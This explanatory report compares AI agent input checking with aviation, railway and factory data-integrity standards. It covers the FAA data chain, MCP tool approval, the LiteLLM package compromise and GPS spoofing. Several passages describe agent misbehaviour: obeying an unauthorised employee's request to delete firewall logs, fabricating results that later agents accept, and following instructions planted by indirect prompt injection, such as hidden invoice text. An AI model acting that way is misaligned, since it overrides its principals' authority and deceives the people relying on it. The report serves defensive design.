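# Standards for what autonomous AI agents may act on without verifying their inputs

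## What it means to check an input before acting on it

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, in a loop, with little human intervention. It may search the web, read a mailbox, run commands on a computer or send a payment. Almost everything it does depends on material someone else produced. An input is anything from outside the agent that can change what it does, such as web pages, emails, documents, sensor values, the output of programs it has called and messages from other agents. Some of these inputs will be wrong, including some that people have deliberately falsified.

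Older automated systems also depend on other people's data. An aircraft's navigation computer, for example, uses a database that the crew did not compile and could not recompute in flight. The safety rules for such systems specify who must check what, how thoroughly, and what a user of data may accept without checking, so no one has to check everything.

*Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out when a company must check the data it receives for navigation, terrain and airport-map databases. The company has no further duty to validate data from an official government source or from a supplier whose processes the FAA has accepted. It must verify and validate data from anyone else through an approved process before passing it on. The checks must be more rigorous when bad data would create more risk.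 The end user, typically an airline, remains ultimately responsible for having data good enough for the purpose.

*Aeronautical Information Services* (2018), a standard from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, requires a national information service to verify, if possible, any data it obtains from anyone other than its foreign counterparts. If it cannot verify the data, it may still distribute it but must clearly mark it as unverified.

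Rules for AI agents are much less settled. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, lists immature standards as one reason agents are risky to deploy.

### The agent loop

An agent reads, decides, calls a tool and reads the result. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program around the model combines the user's request and some standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds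 of tool calls.

Anthropic documents the same cycle for its own agent, Claude Code, with a small example. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that all three now pass. Every step after the first depends on what an earlier step returned. If the test program had reported a false failure, the agent might well have edited correct code.

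Inputs also remain in the model's context after the agent first reads them. According to Anthropic, standing instructions, tool definitions, the conversation, tool calls and their outputs all accumulate during a session. A sentence from a web page that the agent opened at its third step is normally still there at its thirtieth, in the same text as the user's request. When the text approaches the model's limit, the program replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. A user's early warning about a source can therefore be lost while the agent is still using material from that source.

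Some inputs are easy to overlook, including tool descriptions, tool lists, configuration files and the agent's stored memory. The model picks its tools by reading short descriptions of them, so whoever writes a description influences the choice. The six agencies warn that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Bolin notes that an outside server can change its list of tools during a session.

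### Four questions about any input

Checking an input means establishing whether it arrived intact, whether it came from its claimed source, whether it is true and current, and whether the agent has the authority to take orders from it. Engineers call the first two properties integrity and authenticity. The four answers are largely independent, and in real cases inputs have passed some of these checks and failed others.

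In July 2008 Amazon's storage service S3 failed for around eight hours. Its servers constantly exchanged messages about their own state, and a handful of these messages had a single corrupted bit, according to Amazon's explanation, which Data Center Knowledge reproduced. The messages were still intelligible, but the information in them was wrong. According to All Things Distributed's *Root Cause* (2008), the servers spread such messages by gossip, in which each machine passes on what it has received. Slashdot's *Amazon Explains Why S3 Went Down* (2008) records that the messages carried no checksum, a short number that a receiver can recompute to detect damage. The error therefore spread until the servers were spending so much time communicating with each other that they could do no work for customers. The messages came from genuine servers that were authorized to send them, but their contents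 had been corrupted.

A fraudulent email passes an integrity check because it arrives exactly as its writer composed it, even though the writer is not who they claim to be. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or a vendor and persuade an employee to redirect funds to a criminal-controlled account, according to the email-security firm dmarcian. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, puts reported losses from this fraud at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud.

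A message can also be intact and authentic but false. On January 13, 2018, during a drill, Hawaii's emergency management agency told the whole state that a ballistic missile was inbound and that this was not a drill. The employee who sent the alert had missed the instructions identifying the exercise as a test and believed the threat was real, according to the official findings in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Anyone who examined the alert that morning would have found that it came from the agency and that the agency had the authority to tell people to take shelter. The agency took 13 minutes to announce the mistake on social media and 38 to send a correction through the alert system, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

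Information can become false between being recorded and being used, which is why ICAO requires limits on the period for which aeronautical data is effective. The six agencies give the example of a company's customer-support agent that looks up its permissions once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the stored answer. After an attacker takes over a component that the agent works with, the agent goes on calling account-management functions without the fresh check that each request should have required.

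The question of authority matters most for language models. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company has an agent that installs software patches and can write almost anywhere on its machines. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch on all devices and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The request arrived intact, came from a real employee, and contained no false statements. But the employee wasn't authorized to make it, and the agent's own permissions were broad enough to carry it out anyway.

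Material meant only to inform an agent also carries no authority to instruct it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a seller, whose permission to publish content about a product does not imply authority to direct the agent of a customer who reads it. The seller lacks that authority even if everything in the product listing is accurate.

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that the attack works because many applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party data in one stretch of natural language, with no reliable way to keep them apart. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated such attacks against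 real products, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". Developers do rank their inputs. In Codex, every message in the opening prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order) that indicates how much weight its content should have, but this ranking doesn't prevent the agent from following planted instructions.

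### Verification and validation

Safety engineers divide checking into two activities. Verification, in ICAO's definition, is confirmation through objective evidence that data fulfils its specified requirements. Validation is confirmation that it fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. In practice, someone who verifies compares the data with its source and its specification, and someone who validates finds out whether the data is correct and suitable for the job. (In looser usage, "verifying" an input means any check at all before acting on it.)

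Suppose a surveyor records a runway's elevation as 1,240 feet when it is actually 1,420. Every later copy can be on time, correctly formatted and verified against the survey, and the aircraft will still get the wrong height. ICAO's definition of data integrity has the same limit, since it covers loss or alteration after the data originated, not whether the original was right. Suitability is a separate question, because terrain heights good enough for a planning map may be far too coarse for a landing.

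The distinction affects who has to do the work. The FAA's rule for accepted suppliers and official sources removes the duty to validate, though the agency still recommends checks wherever possible to catch errors. An equipment maker that seeks approval for a database without the FAA's letter accepting its data processes must define verification methods for all of its data, but validation methods only for data from unrecognised sources. This is presumably because whoever surveyed the runway is in a much better position than an avionics company to know its height, whereas only the receiver can catch damage that occurs after the surveyor has sent the data.

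Neither activity, as ICAO defines it, is designed to determine whether a system may treat an input as an instruction. That question rarely matters in conventional avionics, because a runway height goes into a fixed calculation and a wrong height produces a known kind of error. Text in a language model's prompt has no such fixed role and can change which task the agent is doing.

### Random faults, honest errors and deception

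An input can be wrong because of a random fault (like the one that began the S3 outage), an honest error (the Hawaii alert) or deliberate deception (the forged vendor email). The cause matters because a check designed for one may miss the others.

A checksum would very probably have caught Amazon's flipped bit. It would not have helped in Hawaii, where the system transmitted the false alert correctly, and it does not stop a forger, who can compute a correct checksum for a false message. The Hawaii agency had not required a second warning officer to confirm a missile alert before it went out. A colleague who had heard the word "exercise" might have stopped it. But two officers looking at the same convincing forgery could both approve it.

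Another difference is that a deceiver can learn the rule an agent uses to check messages and write one that satisfies it. If an agent pays any invoice that is close to last month's amount, a forger will ask for last month's amount. Random faults do not adapt to defences, and engineers can estimate their rate and design for it. The FAA's circular reflects this difference by requiring a data supplier to have a means of confirming that incoming data is not corrupted and, in addition, to document the technical and organisational controls that guard against intentional corruption, including those that ensure the data comes from known sources.

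Agents also make honest errors, which get less attention than attacks in writing about agents. One of the agencies' scenarios starts with agents handing ambiguous subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some of them then fabricate results, and agents further down the line accept these as true, although nobody has attacked the system at that stage.

### The supplier's invoice

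One example involves most of these difficulties. A company tells an agent to pay a supplier's monthly invoice. The agent finds the invoice attached to an email and compares it with the vendor file, the company's own record of its suppliers and their bank accounts. The amount is the usual one, but the bank details differ from those on file.

When the bank account number on an invoice differs from the one in the vendor file, the supplier may have changed banks, or someone may have mistyped a digit in either place. The email containing the invoice may also be fraudulent, a type of fraud whose losses the FBI counts in billions of dollars. The invoice alone can't show which explanation is right, because the number would look the same in each case.

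Knowing that the attachment arrived undamaged helps very little. Checking the sender will expose a forger who writes from a lookalike address, but not one who has broken into the supplier's real mailbox. The email can't establish whether the new account belongs to the supplier, so the agent would have to confirm that another way, such as by calling the supplier's known telephone number or asking the bank. A supplier may tell a customer what it is owed, but the company decides whether an email may change where it sends its money, and the instruction to pay this month's invoice does not settle that. If the attachment also contains hidden text telling the agent to update the vendor file before paying, the case becomes indirect prompt injection.

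Paying the account in the vendor file may also be wrong. The file is another input, which someone entered once and perhaps nobody has looked at since, and if the supplier really has moved, the old account may be closed. The agent can pay the account on the invoice, pay the account on file, ask a person, or hold the payment until it has better information.

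## Accepting data because its supplier is approved

The vendor file in the invoice example is a list of approved suppliers. Someone at the company decided that these firms and bank accounts were genuine, and the staff have relied on that decision since. Airlines also rely on approved suppliers of navigation data, but a regulator examines how a supplier works before its customers may skip validating its data, and the supplier has to keep meeting the regulator's conditions afterwards.

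### From the survey to the flight computer

The FAA's circular on aeronautical databases builds on DO-200B, a standard for processing such data that the industry standards body RTCA published in 2015. Both use the idea of a data chain, the series of organisations that handle a piece of data between its origin and its use in flight. A typical chain runs from a state to a data provider, then to an avionics manufacturer, then to an airline.

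The state's part begins with the surveyed positions of an airport's runway thresholds, gates and obstacles, which the airport's owner or operator normally supplies, according to the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Aeronautical Data Quality Requirements* (2025). If a subcontractor did the survey, the responsible organisation checks it. The state's information service then checks that the data is complete and intact, and publishes it in the Aeronautical Information Publication, the state's official reference for air navigation.

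Bjelkarøy describes the later steps in *From Signal Inspection to Data Validation*. The data provider converts what the states publish into a master set in ARINC 424, a rigid plain-text format from the 1970s. It then extracts the part each customer needs, such as one region without the helicopter procedures. The avionics manufacturer removes or flags any flight-path segments that the flight computer can't process, and compiles the rest into that computer's binary format. The airline loads the result. The data is updated every 28 days.

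By this point the file looks nothing like what the state published, so nobody at the airline could compare the two by eye. Each organisation depends on the work of the one before it, so supplier and receiver agree on written data quality requirements at each handover. The FAA lists seven characteristics of data quality, and ICAO defines each one.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Question about a runway's elevation |
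|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How closely a value matches the true one | Is the figure close enough to the real height? |
| Resolution | The units or digits that express the value | Is it in whole feet or tenths? |
| Assurance level | Confidence that the value has not changed since its origin | Is this still the surveyor's figure? |
| Traceability | A record of changes, back to the originator | Who last amended it? |
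| Timeliness | Whether the data applies to the period of use | Does it hold for this month's flights? |
| Completeness | Whether all the data needed is there | Does every runway have a figure? |
| Format | Whether the structure meets the specification | Can the flight computer read it? |

A value can do well on one of these and badly on another. Bjelkarøy notes that ARINC 424 normally gives positions to a hundredth of an arc second, about 30 centimetres on the ground, which is enough for most navigation aids but too coarse for runway data and instrument landing systems. A position surveyed to the centimetre therefore becomes less useful when someone converts it to ARINC 424, even though nobody has made a mistake. Converting it back doesn't help, because no later processing can make data more precise than the original measurement, as the Tanzanian authority points out.

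### When a receiver may skip validation

The FAA exempts receivers from validating incoming data from two kinds of source. One is a supplier with an FAA letter of acceptance, which confirms that its processes comply with DO-200B or an earlier version. The other is what the FAA calls an authoritative source, meaning a state's Aeronautical Information Publication, an official government source or another source that the FAA recognises as authoritative. The receiver must still check whether the data was corrupted in transit.

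To get a letter, a company sends the FAA its plans and procedures for processing data, including how it controls its own suppliers, traces changes and handles errors. The FAA evaluates these procedures and the quality requirements. It doesn't inspect the database as if it were an aircraft part or ask the company to verify the data inside. A Type 1 letter covers data that isn't tied to any particular equipment, and its holder isn't allowed to supply data directly to an airline for loading into an aircraft. A Type 2 letter lists the equipment the data is compatible with, and is the kind an airline can rely on.

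An airline can load next month's database without a new design approval because the FAA has already accepted the process its supplier will use to produce it. Without a letter, a manufacturer must treat each update that could affect safety as a change to the approved equipment. The FAA doesn't expect that approving a database as part of an aircraft installation will work well for datasets that are large or change more than once a year. Aircraft had used navigation databases since the 1970s, but the FAA had no way to oversee them until it introduced the letters in 2005.

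The weak point is the start of the chain, because DO-200B isn't meant to ensure the quality of data that states originate. ICAO's standards cover that. A wrong runway height in a state's publication can therefore pass through every accepted supplier, so the optional checks that the FAA recommends are worth making. Bjelkarøy describes one such check, in which flight inspectors' software can compare the ARINC 424 data they import with the accurately surveyed positions they already hold and report the differences.

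### What a supplier owes after approval

The holder of a letter of acceptance must audit itself against all the FAA's objectives at least once a year and report major failures to comply. The FAA may also run its own audits, at intervals that depend on the risk and on how well the holder's internal audits are working. A holder that no longer meets the conditions must notify its users and give up the letter.

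If the holder finds an error that could affect flight safety, it must tell its customers, the FAA and, where relevant, the source of the data within 72 hours. It must also try to make sure it receives alerts from others, and it must take any safety-related alert into account before using the affected data.

Every database comes with a release statement that gives the current status of the supplier's letter, any departure from the agreed requirements and any change to the data. For example, if the supplier has deleted a landing procedure because the source data was faulty, it must say so in the statement. Suppliers must also tell customers when the status of a letter held further up the supply chain changes, early enough for customers to react before accepting the next update.

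Some data meets none of the standard's three assurance levels. A supplier may deliver it alongside compliant data, but the agreed requirements should identify it as Level 4, a label warning that it may not satisfy safety objectives. Users must be able to tell it apart from the compliant data. ICAO has a similar rule, under which unverified data stays available but a national service must mark it as unverified.

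An airline that uses only accepted suppliers is still responsible for its data. It must confirm that the quality requirements suit the intended use, although a Type 2 letter settles this for the listed equipment. It must obtain all the data it needs and make sure the data is valid for its flight dates. Before loading each update, it must read the release statement and acknowledge any deviations. It also needs procedures for reporting errors to its supplier and receiving error notices from it.

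### More checking where an error would do more harm

DO-200B uses a data process assurance level to set how much verification and validation a supplier does while processing data. Engineers derive the level from a safety assessment of the aircraft system that will use the data. When a supplier processes data of different levels together, the FAA recommends applying the stricter level to all of it. Otherwise, the supplier must keep the data separate and protect the more critical data. FAA acceptance is unnecessary if bad data would not affect safety, as with a database for pilots who navigate only by sight.

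ICAO sorts data into three integrity classes by how likely it is that using corrupted data would put an aircraft's continued safe flight and landing severely at risk, with the potential for catastrophe. The probability is high for critical data, low for essential data, and very low for routine data. ICAO's definitions express these differences in words, without numerical error rates.

The Tanzanian authority classes the position of a runway threshold, which defines the landing point, as critical because of the needs of automatic landing. It classes navigation aids along a route as essential, because an error could take an aircraft outside its intended path without necessarily causing a disaster. The boundaries between flight information regions are routine, since errors in them don't affect navigation. Obstacles are essential rather than critical. The authority explains that their positions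 must be accurate when someone designs a flight procedure around them, but later corruption of the data should not endanger an aircraft that follows the procedure.

The class then determines how the data must be protected. For routine data, procedures must avoid corruption during processing. For essential data, they must ensure that no corruption occurs at any stage, and may include extra steps. For critical data, they must include extra steps that fully mitigate the risks identified by a thorough analysis of the whole system. How much protection a value needs therefore depends on how it will be used. The same principle could apply to an agent's inputs. For example, a supplier's bank account number needs little checking when an agent is only summarising an invoice, but a great deal when it is about to send money.

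Safety engineers have not always treated data this carefully. Faulkner (2004), in *Data Integrity*, surveyed industrial practice and found little consistency in how companies developed the data their safety systems used. Engineers tended to see data as just part of the software, and often did not apply hazard analysis to it as they did to other components. When they skipped it, they set no integrity requirements for the data, so its importance stayed hidden. Aviation's data chain is therefore a demanding standard to compare agents with, and many older industries might not have met it either.

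### How agents come to trust their tools

An agent gets most of its data through tools, so the closest equivalent of an approved data supplier is an approved tool. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a program called a server offer tools to a language model. These tools may query a database, call another company's service or run a calculation.

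The simplest form of approval is an allowlist, a company's own list of the tools its agents may call. An entry shows that someone at the company permitted the tool, but not how closely they examined it. The entry can also go out of date, since a server the company approved in January may offer different tools in June. Names are a weak basis for a list too, because two servers may each offer a tool called "search". The specification Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises clients not to use server names to tell tools apart, since those may not be unique either.

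Developers can also find servers through a public registry. The official registry, supported by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and others, lists descriptions and installation details, while the code is hosted elsewhere. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or internet domain that appears in a server's name. This authenticity check makes a listing under a company's domain good evidence that the company, or someone with access to its domain, published it.

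The registry relies on the package repositories that host the code to scan it, and on downstream marketplaces to add checks or ratings of their own. Its maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but not buggy servers or servers with known kinds of security weakness. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". This division of labour is reasonable for a catalogue, and the documentation is open about it. The danger is that a marketplace could assume the repository has examined a package while the repository expects others to report problems.

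PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It can't examine each one the way the FAA examines an applicant for a letter, so it relies heavily on outside security researchers who scan packages and report malware.

### Descriptions that come from the tool's own maker

Each MCP server describes its own tools. It can also attach annotations, which are short labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or potentially destructive. The client, the program that connects the agent to the server, can use these labels to decide when to ask a person for confirmation. It might let a read-only tool run without asking but show a warning before a tool deletes files.

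The specification requires clients to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. An earlier edition of the specification, from Model Context Protocol (2025), applied this caution to descriptions of tool behaviour in general and warned that tools amount to arbitrary code execution.

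The maintainers disagreed over whether such labels were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The group settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. If a tool has no annotations, a client should assume that the tool can change things, may destroy them and deals with the outside world. Many servers supply no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults.

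All of this depends on what counts as a trusted server, and practice is much looser than the rule. According to the maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed and make no further distinctions. A careful client can disregard a false read-only label, but it can't easily withhold the tool's written description, because the model needs that description to choose a tool.

A tool's approval is also weak evidence about the quality of the data it returns. The specification lets a server publish a schema, a formal description of the structure of its results, and advises clients to check results against it. In the specification's example, a weather tool must return temperature and humidity as numbers and conditions as text. A client that checks results against this schema will reject a temperature written as a word, but will accept 22.5 degrees when it is freezing. Of aviation's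 seven characteristics, the schema covers format and, to some extent, completeness. Some results can also include the date they were last modified, which helps with timeliness. The protocol's standard fields don't cover accuracy or assurance level.

### The LiteLLM compromise

On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. Developers use this package to connect their programs to language models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched a machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other access keys, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to the company.

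LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used in its release process. PyPI also traces the attack to a stolen access token that a compromised Trivy component had exposed. The attacker appears to have bypassed LiteLLM's usual release process and uploaded the packages directly. The company's public source code remained clean. A user who installed the latest version that morning got it from the right repository, under the right name, and from an account authorized to publish it.

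Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI says they were exposed for 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. It received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's longer window probably accounts for much of the gap between the two counts. Download counts also don't measure the number of victims, since automated systems often install a package many times.

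Many of those at risk had never chosen to install LiteLLM. Agent frameworks and MCP servers, among other software, could install it automatically as a component. Hnyk identified 2,337 packages that depended on it, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

Users who had "pinned" their installation to an earlier version were safe. So were customers running LiteLLM's official container image (a bundle of the program and its components), because the company pins those components. PyPI recommends going further with a lock file, which records a checksum for each package so that the installer accepts only the exact files the developer chose earlier. A lock file protects against later substitution but doesn't verify that the original files were safe, so a developer who created one during the attack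 would have locked in the malware.

PyPI also recommends waiting before installing anything new. With a three-day delay, a developer's machine would have ignored both malicious versions until long after PyPI had removed them. The delay can also hold back security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a system that looks for urgent ones. Waiting works only if somebody else is examining new releases in the meantime. Thirteen users reported this package, and if every user waited three days, the researchers who scan packages would have to do more of the detection.

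After the attack, LiteLLM compared each of its recent published packages with the corresponding source code and looked for known signs of the malware. A receiver could in principle have done the same check beforehand. In a follow-up, LiteLLM (2026) reported that neither its own team nor an outside reviewer, Veria Labs, had found signs of compromise in the last 20 versions. PyPI now encourages publishers to attach digital attestations, which use cryptographic signatures to let users notice when a release did not come through the project's usual process.

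### An audited supplier and a listed tool

The LiteLLM case shows how much approval can leave out, though an audit would not necessarily have prevented the attack. The FAA requires data suppliers to identify security threats and prevent unauthorised access to their data and tools. They must also show that their processing software is fit for purpose and include changes to it in their reporting procedures. An audit against these requirements might have drawn attention to a scanner with access to publishing credentials. But an attacker with a stolen credential bypasses the audited process, and what they publish can look to a customer like any other delivery from an approved supplier.

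More importantly, an FAA letter means that someone has examined how a supplier obtains, checks and corrects its data, and that the supplier has accepted duties if something goes wrong, whereas an entry in the MCP registry means only that a publisher controls a name. Both are useful, but only the letter gives a receiver a reason to skip its own validation. If an agent's developers skip validation because a supplier is listed in the registry, they are dropping a check that nobody else has done.

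The registry also handles warnings differently. When its maintainers remove a server, they mark the entry as deleted, and marketplaces may then drop it from their own lists but don't have to. The maintainers expect marketplaces to fetch updates perhaps once an hour, so a warning could reach them much faster than under the FAA's 72-hour rule. But someone who installed the server last month may never hear about it. Agents also need faster warnings than airlines do. Seventy-two hours is tolerable for an airline that receives a new database every 28 days and reads a release statement before loading it, but users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute.

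A company can close part of this gap by running its own servers, examining the code of those it takes from others, pinning the versions it has examined, and checking the code again before upgrading. MCP's maintainers make a similar distinction between a business running internal servers behind its own access controls and a person installing an unknown server from the internet. The business can reasonably let annotations influence what its agent may do without asking.

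Even then, the approval covers the tool and not everything that passes through it. A company may confirm that a web-search tool works exactly as described, but the pages it returns can come from anyone. An accepted aviation supplier would have to verify and validate such material before delivering it, whereas a search tool generally passes it on unchecked. The MCP maintainers say the safest course is to treat anything that counts as external to a tool as a potential source of untrusted content. In March 2026 they were considering whether tool results, as well as tool definitions, should carry annotations. Annotations on results could do for agents some of what Level 4 does for airlines, provided that someone other than the party whose data was in doubt applied them.

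## Checking that a message is intact, recent and from its stated sender

Data from an approved supplier can still be corrupted in transit, so the FAA requires receivers to check for this even when they are allowed to skip validation. Railways and factories face the same problem many times a second. A signalling centre sends a train instructions on how far it may go, or a sensor signals to a metal press that someone's hand is in the way. These messages may share a network with maintenance data and office traffic.

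### Safe messages over an untrusted network

One solution is to make the whole network safe. Every converter, repeater, switch and router between the two devices would then need its own safety approval, as Control Design's *The Hidden Safety Network* explains. In the alternative, called the "black channel", designers assume nothing about the network and put all the protection in the devices at either end. The sender adds extra data to each message, and the receiver uses it to decide whether the message is fit to use.

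The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets out this approach for factories in *Industrial communication networks* (2024). European railways have their own standard, EN 50159, from the standards body CENELEC. *Railway Applications* (2025), the draft of a new edition, describes the network as "not trusted, or not fully trusted" from a safety point of view. The formal vote on the new edition ended in May 2026, according to the catalogue entry *Railway applications* (2026).

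The draft lists many events that can disturb a message, including broken wires, human error, lightning and wiretapping. No engineer could be sure of listing them all. But whatever the cause, the receiver sees one of only seven errors, and designers can prepare for each.

| Error | Example on a railway | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | "Proceed 800 metres" arrives as "proceed 8,000 metres" | Check code |
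| Repetition | An old permission to proceed arrives a second time | Sequence number |
| Deletion | An order to stop never arrives | Sequence number and time limit |
| Insertion | A message for another train turns up in the stream | Sequence number and identifiers for sender and receiver |
| Wrong order | "Stop" and "proceed" change places | Sequence number |
| Delay | Permission arrives after another train has entered the track | Time stamp or time limit |
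| Masquerade | A message looks as if it came from the signalling centre but did not | Identifiers against accidents, a cryptographic code against forgers |

OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures* describes how one factory protocol combines these defences. The receiving device sends a numbered request for a value. It accepts the reply only if the number, the sender's identifier and the check code are correct and the reply arrives in time. Otherwise it discards the reply and may ask again. If errors become too frequent, it stops passing on real values and substitutes fail-safe ones, such as a command to stop a press.

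A receiver can detect a gap in sequence numbers only when the next message arrives, so it also needs a rule for what to do when no message comes. Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety* describes a protocol in which a timer restarts whenever a device successfully processes safety data. If messages stop, or several check codes in a row are wrong, the timer runs out and the device goes into a safe state. An agent could likewise hold a payment when a fraud-checking service doesn't answer.

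The protection a railway needs depends on who can reach its network. In CENELEC's Category 1, the connected equipment and the network's characteristics are known and fixed, and the risk of unauthorized access is negligible. In Category 2, the designer does not control all of the equipment or the network, but the risk of unauthorized access is still negligible. In Category 3, that risk is not negligible, and cybersecurity standards also apply. Anyone who connects a closed network to another network, even a closed one, must check all the conditions again. By this classification, an agent that reads the open web is in Category 3, and connecting an internal agent to a single outside tool could put it in Category 3 too.

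### How often a check code fails

Many of these systems use a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. The sender treats the message as one long number, divides it by a fixed value using a special form of arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares remainders.

A code of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so if corruption scrambles a message completely, the chance that the code still matches is about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 65,536 for a 16-bit code and 1 in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit code.

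In practice, noise often flips only a few bits, and the odds of detecting the error then depend on the code and the length of the message. In *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a 2015 study for the FAA, Koopman, Driscoll and Hall explain that a code can be guaranteed to catch every error that flips fewer than a certain number of bits. They found that CRCs often performed much better than simpler checksums, and that some published standards contained incorrect information about both.

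The OPC Foundation calculated how often its own 32-bit CRC would miss a corrupted message, at every message length and error rate relevant to its protocol. In the worst case, the code would miss 4.0 in ten billion corrupted messages, about 1.7 times the simple estimate. At some lengths that the protocol doesn't support, the rate was several orders of magnitude higher.

Engineers then multiply this probability by how often corrupted messages arrive. The OPC Foundation designed its protocol to become practically unusable if errors occur more than once in a set interval, which can be as long as ten hours. With that setting, a system that is still running has at most 0.1 errors an hour:

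0.1 × 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ undetected errors per hour

This is one undetected error in 25 billion hours, or nearly three million years.

Such figures are reliable only if their assumptions about noise hold. Koopman and colleagues mostly assume that bits flip independently, and warn that damage to a message's length field can undermine a CRC. The IEC has dropped an approximate formula from its standard, partly because it could give optimistic results. The standard's 2024 amendment also added a model for faults that damage several neighbouring bits at once.

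### Why a forger requires a secret key

A CRC, like any checksum, doesn't stop a forger, so these odds apply only to accidents. The IEC's standard doesn't cover security, so its defences against masquerade are for accidents, such as an ordinary message that happens to resemble a safety message. CENELEC, by contrast, defines a masqueraded message as one that someone has intentionally designed to look authentic.

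The sender can guard against forgery by attaching a message authentication code, calculated from the message and a secret key. The receiver, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. An attacker without the key has to guess the code but, unlike random noise, can keep trying. At a thousand guesses a second, an attacker would get past a 32-bit code after about 50 days on average, if the receiver allowed that many failures. Cryptographic codes are therefore usually longer, often 128 bits or more.

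A digital signature does a similar job with a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signatures are useful when the receiver may later have to prove to a third party, such as a bank, who sent the message.

A valid code or signature doesn't show that a message is recent. An attacker can record a genuine payment order and send it again, so the code or signature must also cover a sequence number or a time. CENELEC notes that encryption makes a message hard to read but does not protect it against corruption, so encryption can't replace a code or signature.

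### False satellite signals in civil aviation

The GPS signals that civil aircraft use carry no authentication code and are very weak after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres. A transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or broadcast stronger imitations that receivers accept as real (spoofing). Armies do both, mainly to confuse drones and missiles, but airliners also pick up these transmissions.

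In spring 2026 a Royal Air Force plane carrying the UK defence secretary was over Estonia when its transponder began reporting that it was 300 kilometres away, moving at 11 kilometres an hour above a lake near St Petersburg. The crew switched to an older, less accurate navigation system. More than 100 passenger aircraft also broadcast false positions that day, according to El Mostrador's *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS* (2026), which carries a BBC investigation.

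The investigation used data from the consultancy SkAI, which counted 17,243 cases of spoofing in the Baltic region in 2024 and 59,447 in 2025. In the Gulf, 14 flights reported spoofing in January 2026, 99 in February and 5,381 in March, after the war with Iran began. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) reports that spoofing and jamming together affect around 900 flights a day worldwide. Governments in the Baltic region reported that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, according to *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* (TRT World, 2025). That is about twice SkAI's figure for the whole year, presumably because the governments also counted jamming.

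An aircraft's clocks, weather radar and terrain warning system may all use GPS, so a false position can affect several systems at once. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a database of ground heights. If the position is false, the system can tell the crew to pull up when they are at a safe height, even if the database has passed every check in the aviation data chain.

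FAA's *GPS Interference*, a set of slides for pilots, warns that crews may be unable to identify the false signal or stop their equipment from using it. They also can't mute the spoken warnings, and must either ignore a warning or carry out the mandatory evasive manoeuvre. Both are risky, because the warning may be real and a sudden climb can itself be dangerous. Hunt quotes Ron Hay, president of an international pilots' federation, who fears that crews will lose trust in these systems as false alarms become normal.

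In December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny, where fog made it difficult to land with ground beacons. After two failed landing attempts the crew turned back. The aircraft later crashed, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Vladimir Putin has since said Russian air-defence missiles were responsible. SkAI's founder, Benoit Figuet, agrees that GPS interference was not the primary cause, but believes it prevented the aircraft from landing where it should have.

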